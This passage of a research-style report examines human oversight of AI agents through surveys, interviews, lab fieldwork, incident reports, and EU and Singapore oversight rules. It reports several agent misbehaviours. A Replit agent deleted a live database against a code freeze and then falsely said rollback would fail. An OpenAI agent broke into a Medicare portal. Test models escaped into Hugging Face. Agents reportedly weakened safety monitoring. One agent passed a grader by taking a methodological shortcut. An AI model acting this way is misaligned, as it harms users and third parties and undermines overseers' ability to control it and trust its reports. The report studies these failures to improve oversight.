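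The two percentages measure different things, so they don't conflict. If an agent writes every line of a change after a programmer has told it which approach to take, the change counts both as AI-written and as needing a person. The 88% could include changes where a programmer typed one sentence of advice and changes where a programmer rewrote half the code. It is good evidence that Google's agents seldom finish a change alone, but it doesn't show how many errors people caught or how many of the changes would have failed without them.

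The success rate of OpenAI's agents varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. A manager who staffed projects based on the 46% average would assign too many people to the training runs and too few to the inference code.

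## Surveys, interviews and fieldwork with people who oversee agents

Usage records show when people approved or interrupted an agent, but rarely why, or what they checked afterwards. To find out, researchers have surveyed teams that build agents, interviewed programmers who use them, and observed a laboratory that tests them.

### How far agents go before they need a person

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main figures cover 86 systems in full service or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, and 60 answered one about how long their agent can work alone. Of those 60, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before it needs a person, and 47% said it takes at most four.

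The figures show that most of these agents worked in short stretches, but not that a person reviewed each stretch. The question was only how many steps an agent can take "until user input is required". A customer-service agent that looks up two records and then waits for the customer's next message counts as needing user input after a few steps, even if nobody checks its work.

The interviews give better evidence that developers deliberately limit their agents. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the order of the work in advance. One AI agent used in insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it works freely only within each step. Another investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports, but cannot change anything. Limits like these reduce the damage an agent can do, regardless of how closely its supervisor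 is watching.

Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about how they evaluate their agents, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues write that the 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could tick every method they used, so the answers don't show which one they relied on most. Red teaming, in which people try to make the agent misbehave, also counted as human evaluation. With so few answers, the share of similar teams that use human evaluation could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

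All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the output. Experts reviewed the answers on which the judge's confidence was low and a random sample of the others. The random sample can expose mistakes the judge made with high confidence.

Agents have improved a great deal since then, but *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a smaller study, also found companies keeping them on limited tasks. It rates the practices of 12 companies on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Seven companies had reached level 1 in production, four level 2 and one level 3. At level 2, agents did jobs such as writing documentation or analysing logs, and a person, a test or another safeguard checked the output before it went any further.

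### How experienced programmers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft.

They did much of their oversight before the agent started. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others drafted a plan with the agent or split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. When planning stalled, one developer wrote the most important part of the code and gave it to the agent as a guide.

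The developers rarely watched an agent work, probably because the pieces of work were so small. One developer found that agents did not recover when corrected after going off course, and that it was better to stop them, rewrite the prompt and start again. People with several agents may work differently. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mentions an internal Anthropic study in which employees managed competing requests from agents and built tools to sort them.

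The developers found the agent's finished code difficult to review because they hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. Each correction also meant another full review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code. One developer still read and approved every line, but many took shortcuts.

Some participants treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of its work. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what the agent did in between didn't matter. Someone who checks only the plan will miss it when the agent departs from that plan, as happened in Jieyu Zhou and colleagues' sessions.

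Others relied on tests. One developer had the agent run an agreed set of tests and show the results, because these were easier to review than the code. Another said that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code, although people would have to take full responsibility for the tests.

Whether this is sensible depends on how many faults the tests catch. Suppose ten of every 100 changes are faulty. If the tests catch eight of the ten, about 2% of the changes that pass are faulty, and reading every line may not be worth the time. But if the agent misunderstood the request and wrote tests to match, the tests might catch only three, and about 7% of the passing changes would be faulty.

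A third shortcut was to skim. One developer glanced at the name and inputs of each function and asked the agent about any that looked unnecessary. Developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

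### What people can report about their own oversight

Interviews are good for learning people's reasons and working habits. A usage log might show that a developer accepted a large change in ten seconds, but not that they had spent an hour on the plan beforehand. But interviews with seventeen volunteers can't show how common a shortcut is, and Dhanorkar and colleagues do not claim that they can.

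People also can't report how many errors they miss, because they usually don't know about them. Most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were confident even when they had missed an error. To measure how many faults the developers missed by taking shortcuts, researchers would have to plant faults or have someone else check the code.

Survey answers can be ambiguous even about simpler facts. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of 11 software teams, reports that 32 of 33 respondents said their agent could act, for example by editing files or running commands. The question did not cover whether they used these abilities or how closely they supervised the agent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Dynatrace reporting that people verified 69% of agents' decisions. Respondents can only guess at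 such a number unless their company records each check, and the number would not show how carefully anyone checked.

### A correct answer from the wrong method

Watching people work can reveal problems they would not think to mention. Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork for *The Oversight Fallacy* with a computational biology team that turns ordinary laboratory work into tests for agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

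In one test, the agent had video data of fruit flies moving while a small light turned on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies. Its final numbers were close enough to the expected ones to pass. But when the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at about the average speed, to represent the whole group. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could give a wrong answer with different flies, and a program that grades only the final result would not reveal that risk.

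Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo checked the data by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. The agent then had to calculate the leg's speed, smooth out the noise and label the leg as swinging whenever its speed passed a cut-off. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to match them to a separate record of when the fly walked.

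Ryo's plot makes serious mistakes quick to spot, but it may not show subtle ones. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between the two languages without adjusting for this will shift every label by one frame. The code will still run, and the two lines on the plot will still alternate.

The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions leave the agent fewer chances to choose a bad method, but the project's supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run. Specifying every step also requires the scientist to do much of the work in advance.

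Reading everything an agent did is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents worked together to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know what an agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in before it does damage. In the products they observed, builders concentrated on letting overseers step in, partly because a confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh recommend linking each part of a result to the steps that produced it, and giving overseers training, time and the authority to stop an agent. They did not test these recommendations. The laboratory cases also can't show how often such errors escape notice elsewhere, because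 the laboratory team's job was to look for them.

### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people become worse overseers the more they use agents. Judging an agent's work takes expertise, attention and an up-to-date sense of the task, which people maintain partly by doing the work themselves. Once an agent does the work, they get less practice and become less able to spot mistakes, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. The agents may then get worse too if developers train them on users' approvals, because tired users who approve anything fluent will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

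Little of the evidence for this argument comes from agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers who describe supervising agents as dull, and they cite the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. These sources show boredom and shortcuts, but they don't measure a loss of skill. The developer who relied on an agent while working in Go, for instance, had only just started using the language. The sources also overlap, because Samir Passi co-wrote the interview study, the laboratory study and this argument.

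The rest of the evidence comes from other settings. Research on aviation and other older forms of automation supports the claim that operators lose skill and awareness. Medical research covers doctors and nurses who face repeated computer alerts. In chatbot research, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is far from showing that they would miss a dangerous command.

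Mitchell and colleagues also group tiredness with lost expertise, though the two may need different remedies. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which looks like tiredness and might improve after a break. Overseers would lose expertise over months, and rest would not restore it. The evidence from agents is much stronger for tiredness than for lost expertise.

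Some people who work with agents worry about losing skills. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that the study raised concerns about skill loss. Anthropic also found that employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work. Participants in *Agentic AI in Industry* feared losing track of their own code because agents wrote it faster than people could review it. These worries are a good reason to measure skills, though they don't show that skills have declined.

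Some evidence goes against the idea that practice makes people passive. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, although the two groups may have differed from the start. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the claim that oversight takes skill, but provide no evidence that experience with agents reduces that skill.

A direct test would randomly assign some programmers to do part of their work without agents for several months, then compare how many planted errors each group caught. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study.

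They respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help but can be wrong, and that checking them takes the same attention that agents wear down. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on people's preferences would pass on the judgments of poor overseers.

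They do not consider whether software might be better than people at approving routine actions, as it was in Anthropic's experiment. If it is, people's expertise matters most for judgments the software can't make, such as whether one fly can represent a group.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies but test none. They present two as new: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's writing style changes as its user tires. Related experiments offer some evidence on several of the others.

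| Remedy | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Software checks actions as well as people | Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands |
| Approval prompts direct attention to what matters | Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, mostly because people had more information |
| People record their own view before seeing the agent's | Similar methods can reduce overreliance on AI decision aids, but users may like them less |
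| Training in how to evaluate AI output | After feedback on their work, people fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, but there was no comparison group |
| Employers plant errors to check reviewers' attention | Experiments have measured attention this way, but not whether it keeps people alert |
| Regular work without AI, breaks and rotation | Mitchell and colleagues report no results with agents |

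Employers could also track how long people take to review an agent's work. If a reviewer's times fall, they might have stopped paying attention or become faster with practice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who knew they were being timed could leave a prompt open longer before approving it.

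Planted errors measure attention more directly, but an employer needs many of them to judge one person. If a reviewer gets one planted error a week and catches ten in 20 weeks, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. A team of 20 reviewers would produce 400 results in the same period, enough to estimate the team's average to within about 5 percentage points.

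## Incident reports and the rules on human oversight

Real incidents can reveal failures that experiments with approval prompts miss, such as an agent that acts without asking or a warning that arrives three months late. But after an incident, people have to use messages, logs and company statements to work out what went wrong and who should have caught it, which researchers already know when they plant an error.

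### An instruction to ask first

Replit runs a service on which people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. It did this even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

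The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. The rollback did work, and he recovered the data. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had.

Lemkin had given a clear order in advance, but it was only an instruction to the model, like the airline's rule about cancellations. The software did not wait for his decision when the agent issued the command.

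Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and wrote that it "should never be possible". The company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Tom's Hardware reports that code freezes should also hold in future. Separating the databases is probably the most dependable of these changes, because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction and the user isn't watching.

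Lemkin also posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what caused the incident. A model asked to explain itself will write something plausible, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that hide failures. After an incident, a user should therefore check the damage and the possible remedies without relying on the agent.

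### A breach that took three months to reach the government

In June 2026, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mainly from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

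The published sequence of events includes no human decision between the research task and the breach. OpenAI's security team later found the incident in a review of billions of past runs.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June (Australian time) to OpenAI's internal record of it | At most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
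| From the email to the agency's first look at it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | Nine days |

OpenAI had sent the email to an address for public tips, which the agency's security staff checked once a day. The government accounted for only nine of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it.

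The known damage was small. OpenAI assessed its own agent's actions and told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, deleted data or kept its access.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

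The prime minister's department, PM&C, also examined the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises when and how OpenAI first disclosed the incident. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and was not ready to recognise an incident of this kind. It recommends that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported by set deadlines.

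### Models that left a test environment

A month after the Medicare breach, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, says OpenAI was measuring the models' maximum hacking ability. To do this, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models*.

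OpenAI had deliberately weakened one safeguard, so it relied more on the test environment to contain the models. The models escaped that environment and reached the open internet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and contained it. OpenAI later published a 38-page report, for which it worked with the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that the report also covers steps to prevent a repeat.

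Supervision can also fail because an agent interferes with it. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had found agents weakening its safety monitoring.

None of these cases involves a person who approved a harmful action without understanding it, although most of Anthropic's paid testers did so. Such mistakes may be less likely to become public as oversight failures. If Lemkin had clicked "yes" on an unclear request to delete his database, the log would have recorded his consent, and he might have blamed himself and posted nothing.

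### What a collection of incidents can show

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure is possible, and often how it happened. Estimating how common the failure is also requires knowing how many times agents did similar work without failing.

Suppose one agent carries out 10 million tasks and fails seriously in 100, and users report ten of those failures. Another carries out 10,000 tasks and fails seriously in five, and users report all five. The second agent fails 50 times as often but has half as many reports.

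Reports also depend on someone noticing a failure and choosing to publish it. Lemkin posted publicly about his experience, and news outlets repeated his account. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists five reports of the incident. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's collection gathers cases automatically from news sources. A collection that relied on the news would have missed the Medicare breach all summer.

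Successful oversight leaves even less of a public record, because there is usually nothing to report when a programmer rejects a dangerous command. An incident database therefore can't show whether human oversight fails in most cases or only in a few. Compulsory reporting would make the count of failures more complete, but regulators would still need to know how much the agents were used.

### What Article 14 requires

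The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

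The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
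- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. As in Anthropic's experiment, the second check will probably add less protection than it seems to, because two people looking at the same misleading photograph tend to make the same mistake.

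Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so regulators could ask for evidence that they can. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

### Which systems it covers, and when

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product and affects safety, or because of its use. The second group, listed in Annex III of the Act, includes systems for biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment and access to education, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. An AI agent can fall into either group, but being an agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that writes software or changes airline bookings probably would not.

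Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the article's wording.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

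One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, but it covers how providers manage quality. The others are still in development.

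Many older systems will remain exempt for longer. If a provider puts a recruitment agent on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Providers often replace an agent's underlying model, so many agents could lose the exemption if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

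### Graduated oversight in the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed advice on agents. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, government institutes and universities. It has no legal force.

Its companion report on agents assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Between those points, people can watch the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. The report cites Singapore government guidance that gives four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

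OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, shows how such levels can work. It asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Under graduated autonomy, a company relaxes its approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This makes sense in principle, but showing that serious errors are rare takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 irreversible actions wrong, a company would need to see about 3,000 of them in a row without a mistake. Anthropic classified 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled as irreversible. At that rate, the agent would have to make about 375,000 tool calls to reach 3,000 irreversible actions, and a new model might behave differently enough that the company would have to start counting again.

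The record's accuracy also depends on how well reviewers check the agent's work. If they miss half of its errors, the agent will appear to make half as many as it does, and the company may relax its checks too soon. Bengio and colleagues recognise approval fatigue as a problem and warn that attackers may try to cause it. They also call for more research on how oversight works after release.

The report also advises developers to put the controls for stopping an agent outside the agent's own reasoning, where it cannot tamper with them, and to provide milder options than a complete shutdown, such as slowing the agent or cutting off its access to sensitive resources. It recommends that the organisation controlling the agent's working environment be able to undo what the agent has done.

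### The incidents as a test of the rules

Article 14 would probably not have covered any of the three systems, even if it had been in force where and when the incidents happened, because none was doing the kind of work listed as high-risk. The incidents are still useful for checking whether Article 14's measures address the ways agents fail.

A stop button would have done little for Lemkin, because an agent can delete a database with one command. Being able to reverse the deletion was more useful, and he could, though the agent told him otherwise. The Singapore report's advice to require approval before irreversible actions, with controls outside the agent, fits this case better. If the harness had held the deletion for his approval, he could have decided whether to allow it, but he would still have needed a prompt that made clear which database the agent was about to delete.

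In the Medicare case, OpenAI presumably could have stopped the agent, but only if someone noticed what it was doing. Its failed attempt to obtain non-public health data was an early warning, and a rule that paused agents after unusual behaviour might have caught that attempt. Software would have had to do most of the monitoring, because it was four in the morning in Canberra and there were billions of runs.

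The people at risk were also outside the company. Article 14 gives powers to a system's overseers, but a foreign agency whose portal an agent enters has no way to monitor or stop that agent. It depends on its own security and on being told quickly about a breach. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of recording it, the agency would have been warned at least 26 days earlier. The warning could still have come as late as 57 days after the breach, so faster detection would have helped more than a reporting deadline alone.

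The Hugging Face incident supports the advice to keep controls outside the agent, but it also shows that such controls can fail. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into systems, and the test environment was itself a system they could attack. A human checkpoint at its boundary would help only if the models could not get around that too.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of Article 14's measures, because a provider could train every overseer to recognise the bias and they could still miss most errors. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, three-quarters of people noticed nothing wrong even when an alert interrupted them at a suspicious answer.

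### Ben Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm as well as fall short. He found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He also found that relying on this oversight creates a false sense of security and gives governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial systems. When a system makes an error, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

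In the Replit case, Masad accepted that the deletion was the company's fault. If Lemkin had approved it through a vague prompt, the deletion might have looked like the customer's mistake, even with the same design, and Replit would have had less reason to separate the databases.

Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve these justifications through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. If nobody could show that the oversight worked, the agency would have to find another safeguard or do without the algorithm.

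His argument concerns government algorithms, many of which advise an official who makes the final decision. The first half of his proposal is easy to apply to agents, since a company can plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch. Democratic approval suits an agent that handles welfare claims better than one that edits a private company's code.

There are also good reasons to keep requirements for human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green and share many of his doubts, point out that developers can't test every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so someone has to assess what it does while it is working. People also do more than catch errors. An airline customer can give consent that no reviewer can give for her, and someone refused a job or a benefit needs a person with the authority to reverse the decision. A company that removed these people because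 they catch few dangerous commands would lose these other functions, which the experiments did not measure.

These reasons support giving people the power to consent, overrule and stop, but they don't justify counting a person's presence as proof of safety. Article 14 could accommodate this distinction because it already requires oversight to be effective. The European standards bodies could ask providers to test overseers on realistic errors and report how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they overrule. A provider whose overseers did badly would then have to add safeguards that don't depend on the overseers' attention, as Replit did when it separated its databases.
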